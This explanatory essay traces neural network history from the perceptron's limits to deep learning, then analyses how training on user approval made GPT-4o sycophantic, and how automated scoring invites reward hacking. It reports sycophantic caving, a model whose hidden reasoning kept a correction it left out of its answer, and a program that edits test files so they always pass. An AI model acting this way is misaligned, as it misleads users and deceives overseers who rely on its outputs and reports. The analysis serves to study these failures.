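### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the rule "one or the other, but not both". Take two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. The output unit has weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *θ*, and it switches on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*. To compute exclusive-or, it must satisfy four conditions:

- Neither input on, output off: 0 ≤ *θ*
- Only the first on, output on: *w*₁ > *θ*
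- Only the second on, output on: *w*₂ > *θ*
- Both on, output off: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however long the training goes on.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit also receives each input with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. If one input is on, the total is 1 and the output is on, but if both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output is off.

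Researchers already knew in the early 1960s that an extra layer would help in this way, but they had no good procedure for finding the weights. The correct values for the output units are known during training, but nobody knows in advance what values the hidden units should have.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert, both at MIT, studied perceptrons in which each association unit takes signals from only part of the grid. They needed a restriction like this because otherwise one association unit could do the whole task and there would be nothing to prove. They called the largest number of points that any one unit depends on the "order" of the perceptron.

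One of Minsky and Papert's test problems was parity, or whether the number of black points on a grid is odd. (With two points, this is exclusive-or.) They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its units takes in every point on the grid. Another problem was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. For this problem, the number of points that some units must take in grows without limit as the grid grows, and reaches many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100.

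Their proof for units that each cover only a small circle is short and has the same structure as the one for exclusive-or. It uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The original is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces. Let *s* be the perceptron's total for the original figure, minus the threshold, and let *a* and *b* be what the changes at the left and right ends add to it. No unit covers both ends, so changing both must add *a* + *b*. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs *s* ≤ 0, *s* + *a* > 0 and *s* + *b* > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives *s* + *a* + *b* > −*s*, which is at least 0, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

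Minsky and Papert also had practical objections. For some problems, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. The guarantee that training will eventually succeed is of little use if training takes longer than trying every combination of weights. By their estimate, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and the machines usually did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly on harder ones.

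Minsky and Papert proved much less about networks with more layers. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, they wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to these networks. Their "intuitive judgement" was that adding layers would be "sterile", but they thought it important to research whether they were right. O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls this judgement the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, since they labelled it as intuition and invited others to refute it.

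Many readers took the intuition for a theorem. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert complained that AI researchers had used the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, although more than half of it was about things perceptrons could do. But he admitted in the same essay that some hostility had been behind the research, and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money from being wasted on neural networks.

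Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. This is true, but people can count them. His better argument was that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single layer as a first step, but he conceded that work on four-layer networks had been difficult. Nobody in 1970 had a good way to train a deep network, and both sides were guessing about whether anyone would find one.

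### Did the book cut off the money?

The dates Olazaran collected don't fit very well with the popular story that *Perceptrons* ended the funding of neural networks. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966, hired one of Minsky's students to teach its members the programming language LISP, and turned to building a robot. By then, Bernard Widrow at Stanford University, who had also struggled to train networks with several layers, was adapting his learning rule for antennas and telephone systems, with some success.

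Rosenblatt carried on, but he couldn't get the money for a large machine. ONR typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, whereas the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff of ONR was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. American science funding also grew more slowly from about 1965, and an amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required the research it funded to have a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

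The grants stopped three years before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the book can't have ended them. Its arguments could have contributed, since they were well known by the mid-1960s and Minsky had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute. The book probably did more to discourage people from entering the field afterwards. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later described its effect as dampening. Minsky boasted in 1981 that ten years had passed without another significant paper, which was unfair to Grossberg and several others.

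AI as a whole grew during the 1970s. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership of the main American AI interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. But neural networks lost out on funding, most of which went to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Cyc belongs to this tradition.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, explains this as the closure of a controversy. He argues that both sides could interpret the theorems in their own favour, and that symbolic AI won because it had ARPA's money and increasingly powerful digital computers, while most of the people who might have answered Minsky and Papert had already left. In his account, the belief that the proofs had ruled out progress was itself a result of symbolic AI becoming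 the established and legitimate approach.

This account fits the dates, but Olazaran goes too far in claiming that Minsky and Papert's case was no more rational than their opponents'. The theorems were true, and nobody could reliably train a network with more layers. An official in 1969 had good reason to refuse Rosenblatt a bigger perceptron. Even Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless. But neither the theorems nor the failures up to then ruled out a method for training networks with more layers.

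### Those who carried on

A small number of people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly far from the main AI laboratories. Many moved towards psychology or the study of the brain. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States worked on how a network could store memories. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how connections between nerve cells form orderly maps. Others, including Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari, worked in Japan. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, recalled that they had worked pretty much in isolation. In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton organised a small meeting where some of them could discuss their work, and two years later Rumelhart and his colleagues formed a research group.

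In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the account of backpropagation that made it widely known. (Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 thesis, but few people noticed.) The old units switched abruptly from off to on, so a slight change to a weight usually made no difference to the output and didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used units whose output rises smoothly, which made it possible to calculate how much a slight change to any weight, including those of hidden units, would raise or lower the error.

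The calculation starts from the error at the output and works backwards. At each layer it multiplies by the weight of the connection and by the slope of the unit's response, which is how much the unit's output changes for a small change in its input. The training program then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or and other tasks that need hidden units.

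Minsky and Papert had suggested that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer networks, or else a profound reason why they couldn't learn. Backpropagation often worked in practice, although it can get stuck at poor weights and has no convergence guarantee like the one for single-layer networks.

### The next defect

The repeated multiplication in backpropagation caused a new problem. Most researchers used an S-shaped response, whose slope is never more than 1/4. If the weights are around 1, a signal that passes back through ten layers shrinks to at most (1/4)¹⁰ of its original size, which is less than a millionth. The layers nearest the input then hardly learn. Larger weights can make the signal grow out of control. Sepp Hochreiter analysed these vanishing gradients in his 1991 thesis, and Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994.

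Neural networks went out of favour again in the 1990s, this time facing a strong competitor, the support vector machine. It separates two classes of examples by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and its training reliably finds the best solution for the chosen settings. In 1998, Yann LeCun and his colleagues compared many methods on the same handwritten digits. Their best single network and the best support vector machine each misread 0.8%. Support vector machines were much easier to train, so it was reasonable to prefer them, as many researchers did.

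The networks were still useful. LeCun's were part of a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. People who stayed with the approach also found ways around the vanishing gradients. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a network with a path that let the signal travel back without shrinking. In 2006 Hinton's group showed that training a deep network one layer at a time gave it a better starting point. Other researchers adopted a simpler unit whose slope is exactly 1 whenever it is active, so multiplying by it does not shrink the signal.

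An image recognition contest in 2012 changed most people's minds about neural networks. The contest provided about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled. Programs made five guesses for each test image, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The winners had error rates of about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network and got 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used other methods, got 26.2%.

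Their best entry combined several networks, some of which had trained on additional images. Without those networks, the error was 16.4%, still far lower than any other team's. Each network had about 60 million adjustable numbers. Training still used backpropagation and took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

### Why this was not escalation

Under the three-part test, the neural network researchers knew of the defects and invested further. But the approach's prospects and the available alternatives gave them reasonable grounds to do so, at least on the scale at which most of them worked.

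The 1969 proofs applied to one version of the approach. Anyone could choose weights by hand that made a network with a hidden unit compute exclusive-or, but it was not yet clear whether a machine could learn them. Vanishing gradients were also a fault of particular designs, and analysis of the problem showed which quantities a better design would have to change. In both cases, researchers could say what they would try next and why it might help.

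The investments were also small. At $50,000 a year, supporting one group for the 17 years from 1969 to 1986 would have cost $850,000, an amount ARPA could have spent on a single large project. The groups worked in several countries and on different ideas, so one group's mistake did not commit the others to it. Nobody had a large past investment in the whole approach to justify, whereas Cyc depended on one founder and one company.

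Refusing Rosenblatt a large machine and continuing with small projects could therefore both have been right. If ONR had given him several million dollars after 1969 to build a bigger single-layer perceptron, that would have looked a lot like escalation, and the success of deep networks decades later would not have justified it.

The networks also needed more data and computing power, and both were becoming cheaper for reasons unconnected with neural networks. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski estimated that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, a rate that would make the same money buy 100,000 times as much computing after another 25 years. He calculated that at this rate $3 million would buy processing power comparable to the brain's by about 2015, though he doubted that existing technology could get there. The web later supplied more photographs than any laboratory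 could have collected by itself, but no outside source supplied the hand-written knowledge that Cyc needed.

Keeping a few groups going, rather than stopping until computing got cheaper, had option value because somebody had to notice when the hardware was good enough and know what to do with it. This argument is easier to make for the 1990s than for 1970, when the lack of a training method was a more obvious obstacle than the lack of fast computers.

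### Only the winners are remembered

Stories like this one suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted or succeeded. Suppose 100 research programmes each persist for twenty years against the advice of most experts, and five succeed. The leaders of those five will be invited to explain how they ignored the doubters. Someone who hears only from them will conclude that persistence works, even though the other 95 programmes also persisted and failed.

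Lenat was at least as persistent as Hinton, but his project, Cyc, failed. Cyc is still famous, whereas most failures are forgotten, even those of famous people. In the 1960s Rosenblatt also ran experiments on transferring memories between rats. They came to nothing, and few accounts of how his work was vindicated discuss them at length.

Hindsight also makes it easy to identify the small investments and the falling cost of computing as the reasons this programme deserved to continue. Testing whether these features predict success would require a list from about 1970 of all the unfashionable approaches that shared them, including those since forgotten. The history of neural networks shows that a proof against one version of an approach doesn't refute the others, but a research director can't use it to estimate the odds that a different troubled approach will succeed.

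## Training chatbots on user approval: GPT-4o and after

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot on people's opinions of its answers. This has made chatbots much more useful, but it can also make them sycophantic, meaning they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Researchers had measured this defect by 2022. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on user approval. It withdrew the update within days. By December its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking staff to make "better use" of the same kind of data.

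### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins after developers have shown the model examples of good answers to imitate. It goes like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best. The developers collect many such choices.
2. The developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the choices. It gives each answer a number, *r*, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people will prefer. In the most common version, named after Bradley and Terry, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of 0.5 means a 62% chance.
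3. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limits how much the training can change.

The reward model predicts which answers people would choose, so the developers don't have to ask a person about every answer. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, training the chatbot on these predictions will reward agreement.

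### Why it can amplify sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They study an ideal case in which training finds the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. The trained model's probability of giving answer *y* is then

new probability of *y* = (old probability of *y*) × e^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*

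where *β* is how hard the training pushes for reward, and *Z* is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before RLHF, the model endorses the belief with probability 0.3 and corrects it with probability 0.7. The reward model gives 1 to the endorsement and 0.5 to the correction. At *β* = 2, the endorsement's weight is 0.3 × e², or about 2.22, and the correction's is 0.7 × e¹, or about 1.90. After RLHF, the model endorses the belief 2.22/(2.22 + 1.90) ≈ 54% of the time. At *β* = 4, it does so 76% of the time.

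A reward gap of 0.5 means that only 62% of people would prefer the endorsement if they saw both answers. With enough pressure, training therefore turns a moderate bias among raters into a much stronger one in the model. A model that rarely endorses the belief at first is much safer. A starting probability of 0.1% rises to only 0.7% at *β* = 4.

In general, agreement grows if the average of e^(*βr*) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. Under light training (small *β*), this depends on which group has the higher average reward, but harder training gives more weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, earns 3, for an average of 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, training at *β* = 0.1 lowers that slightly to 29.7%, but training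 at *β* = 1 raises it to 43%. A developer who tests a lightly trained model may therefore misjudge what further training will do.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

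They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which has a similar effect to RLHF. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. So RLHF can also make a model more willing to correct people, and the reward favoured correction on most of the prompts. Over the full set, however, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

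Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty, *λ*, from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(*βr*) over agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average over corrections. (If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary.) In the example it gives 0.5, which brings the endorsement's reward down to that of the correction. Training then leaves the probability of endorsement at 30%, however hard it pushes. It doesn't bring it below 30%, since the penalty only prevents training from making things worse.

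Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier researchers who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing among answers. In practice, it is hard to detect which answers endorse a false belief, because people often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one through what it leaves out. A model trained with the penalty would also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

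Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts than when they rate replies to other people's. A person who shares a misconception tends to prefer the answer that repeats it. Someone rating replies to his own prompt always shares the mistake in it, while some people rating replies to another person's prompt won't. They haven't tested this, but a company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval relies on people rating replies to their own prompts.

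### Where sycophancy enters training

RLHF may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of small open models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. They measured the probability the models gave to each answer on multiple-choice questions and found two kinds of sycophancy, which seem to have different origins.

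The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" placed before the question. Models that had only been pretrained already deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each model family on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the finished models ranked the two claims in the same order as the pretrained models they were built from.

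The second kind is giving way when the user disagrees. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were surest of. They gave way even more often when the user named another answer, and most then dropped their surest answers nearly as often as the ones they were least sure of, although the user had given no reason.

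The models already behaved this way after learning to imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences, so replacing the preference data wouldn't remove all sycophancy. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family, which fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that the effect depends on what the reward favours. The main experiments used two-turn conversations and models far smaller than GPT-4o, so they can't show how much of GPT-4o's behaviour came from each stage.

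### What people knew before 2025

In 2021 a researcher warned that training might produce "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above everything else, and by 2022 Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had a test for sycophancy. Yao and colleagues summarize the findings published over the next few years. In 2022 Perez and colleagues reported that large models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased this tendency nor removed it. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, made it worse. The same year the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's models. The pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy, but later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

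The most relevant evidence came from Sharma and colleagues, who found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Several groups also found that chatbots would drop a correct answer after a simple challenge, on 10% to 80% of questions.

OpenAI's own experience gave it reason to worry about how users responded to a flattering or affectionate chatbot. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends, after some users became dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

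By 2024 OpenAI had good evidence that raters sometimes reward agreement and that chatbots give in to users too easily. Researchers still disagreed about the cause, and nobody had shown how large the effect would be in a model trained on the approval of hundreds of millions of users.

### LUPO

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI trained it. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same question and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal that its staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

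People who had worked on the model told the reporters that early versions, trained heavily on this signal, were not noticeably better at science or reasoning on internal tests. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where anyone can compare answers from two models and vote for one. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, which one of these sources called a "wow" bump.

This success led engineers to keep using the signal for later updates, although some staff had already warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. The reporters do not name these staff or say how specific they were, so it is hard to know how much their managers should have learned from the warnings.

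### The update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company post-trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In the April update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

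Engineers had produced many candidates for the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned that one, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. In both accounts, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy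 among its pre-release checks and gave the favourable results from users more weight than the testers' doubts.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd flattery. In one, cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

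OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It now also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

The previous version, GG, was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Altman had complained on the Sunday that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. By Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, those updates included GG. They report that OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI had released HH by mistake, through a process that lacked the right test, but it restored GG when Altman already considered it sycophantic.

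### From the rollback to the "code red"

During the spring and summer, reports spread of people becoming delusional or suicidal while using ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it; nine people were hospitalised and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August. He had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the release of HH. Cases collected by reporters can't show how many people would have fallen ill anyway, but some of the conversations they describe are alarming regardless.

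In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a statement from that month in which the company admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The new model flattered people less, and outside psychiatrists judged it safer, though they found that it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI had also found a way to train directly against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the GPT-5 system card, the company's published safety report on the model, describes a reward signal for this purpose.

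Many users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

Altman declared a "code red" at the start of December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes the code red as an eight-week effort. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman, in a memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal, told staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena.

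"Better use" could mean safer use, such as the attention to long-term satisfaction OpenAI had promised in April. But LM Arena records quick choices between two answers, much like the comparisons that had trained GPT-4o, and a model can climb its rankings by being pleasant. Aiming for a high ranking is in tension with OpenAI's lesson from the rollback, which was to distrust favourable user ratings when testers had doubts.

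### Had OpenAI mitigated the worst effects?

OpenAI has replied to this criticism that it dealt with the worst effects first. Altman announced in October 2025 that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and Schechner and colleagues report that he took the same view of user signals when he wrote the memo. The psychiatrists' assessment of GPT-5 gives him some support. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users. It's hard to say whether that figure is reassuring without knowing how many of them would have shown the same signs without a chatbot.

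GPT-4o itself was harder to fix. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, though software developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had taken on the warmth people liked in it. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, a reprint of a February Wall Street Journal report, gives another reason. According to people briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that the company found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. If so, the mitigation for this model was not good enough even by OpenAI's own standards.

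By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, and at least one who had killed someone else. The lawsuits' claims are allegations, and GPT-4o also has grateful users. One man in Arizona told the reporters the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

Newer models have mixed results on sycophancy tests. Most now do very well on simple tests, such as whether a model accepts a false statement or retracts a correct answer after one challenge. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and method, and concludes that these tests have become too easy to be informative.

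Longer conversations are more revealing. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a stubborn, mistaken user and argued with the model being tested for up to 25 turns. Tang and colleagues counted a collapse when the tested model endorsed the user's mistake as simply true. Each question in one set of 100 contained a false factual assumption, and each question in the other set contained a stereotype.

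| Model | False assumption: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The factual figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong at the start. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, and held to this until the twelfth turn. In its reasoning before giving way, it described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its answer. Across the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. Because the models often still had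 the right answer, teaching them more facts would do little to prevent these collapses.

Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, which uses more ordinary situations, such as a worried employee who wants help to justify manipulated data. Each conversation has five messages from a simulated user. The eight widely used models tested tended to yield to the user under sustained pressure. The researchers had favoured scenarios that another model failed, so the test is harder than a random sample of conversations.

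Telling the models to put accuracy first made them overcorrect and become cold towards the user, which many people had also disliked about GPT-5. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that a model can be both truthful and kind, so they score the two separately. But they also report that nobody has yet established a training method that reliably removes sycophancy, since it can appear even when developers carefully filter the training data.

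None of these tests compares the same model trained with and without user signals, so they can't show what the December memo did. In Tang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra resisted better than the three other commercial models but still gave in too often.

### Was it escalation?

OpenAI clearly met the first condition of the three-part test by the time of the December memo, because it had already published an account of how user feedback could produce sycophancy. It probably knew enough in April too, given the earlier research, the staff warnings and the testers' doubts, though it did not know how sycophantic HH would be in wide use. It also met the second condition, at least in intention, because Altman asked for more effort on user signals.

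The third condition is whether prospects and alternatives justified continuing. Managers valued LUPO because it had increased daily use, and they expected it to do so again at a time when competitors were gaining and OpenAI had made $1.4 trillion of commitments for data centres and chips. Sunk cost explains very little here, since none of the reporting describes managers defending LUPO because of the work already put into it, or using it after it had stopped attracting users. Even the return to GG preserved abilities that would be useful in future, though it may look like reluctance to throw work away.

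The expectation of growth may have been too optimistic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. This does not show that user signals had stopped helping ChatGPT grow, since it might have missed the target by more without them.

Expected growth is therefore the motive that best fits the evidence, with much of the harm falling on people outside the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that training on user approval is worth 100 to a company and does its users a net harm of 300. If the company bears a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation, it gains 70 by continuing, no matter what it has already spent. The company and its users together lose 200. The company would have a financial reason to stop only if it bore more than a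 third of the harm.

Nobody has shown, then, that this was escalating commitment when judged by OpenAI's own business interests, but releasing HH was a poor decision for users, even without hindsight. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy three years earlier, and OpenAI could have kept the older version for a few weeks while it built its own. It could have done so without giving up user feedback, which is often informative (a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong). The December memo is harder to judge, because by then OpenAI had such tests and a reward signal against sycophancy, and it has not published how it then used the data.

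The lawsuits could change OpenAI's calculation by making it bear more of the harm. Lawyers suing the company say the lawsuits pushed it to retire GPT-4o, although they have an interest in that explanation. One of them, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI should have acted faster. By February 2026, the courts had got no further than combining the cases.

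## Reinforcement learning with automated scoring: reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, described the result in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016).

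Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. It was a curiosity in 2016, but in 2026 OpenAI named it as a main cause of its own models' break-in at another company. By then, OpenAI and its competitors had greatly expanded the kind of training that produces it, in which a program scores the model's work. This training does not use people's opinions of the answers, which were the source of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

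### Why automated scoring invites cheating

A scoring program is inexpensive and consistent, and can mark a million answers overnight. It suits any task whose result a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. Since 2024 developers have relied on automated scoring to train reasoning models, which write a long "chain of thought" before they answer. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from this training.

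Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that determines whether a given year is a leap year, and scores the program only on four tests: 1900 (no), 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). A correct program applies the rule that a leap year is divisible by 4, but not by 100 unless it is also divisible by 400. Another program returns yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year. It passes all four tests and earns the same reward, although it is wrong about 2028. A third program changes the file that contains the tests so that they always pass.

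The developer can defend against the second program by adding more tests and keeping them secret, but the third requires a separate defence, such as locking the file. Real tasks can involve thousands of files and all the tools on a computer, so there are many more ways to cheat than anyone can list beforehand.

How quickly cheating spreads depends on how hard the task is. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and the developer keeps those that pass and trains the model to produce attempts like them, in the same proportions. Say that a share *h* of the attempts cheat and always pass, while honest attempts pass with probability *s*. Among the attempts that pass, the ratio of cheating to honest ones is

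*h* / ((1 − *h*) × *s*)

Each round of training therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/*s*. If 1% of attempts cheat at the start, this is what happens:

| Rounds of training | Easy task (*s* = 90%): share that cheat | Hard task (*s* = 5%): share that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 99% |

In real training, honest attempts also improve, which slows the spread of cheating. But developers want to train on tasks that a model can barely do, and those are the tasks where cheating increases reward the most.

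If a detector catches a share *d* of the cheating attempts and those attempts get no reward, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by (1 − *d*)/*s*, so cheating declines only if *d* is greater than 1 − *s*. On the easy task, catching 11% of the cheating is enough. On the hard task, the detector has to catch more than 95%, and on an impossible task, missing even one attempt in a thousand lets cheating spread. The developer can also deduct points for cheating, but this helps only against the kinds the detector can catch, and training still rewards the rest.

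### Experiments with reasoning models

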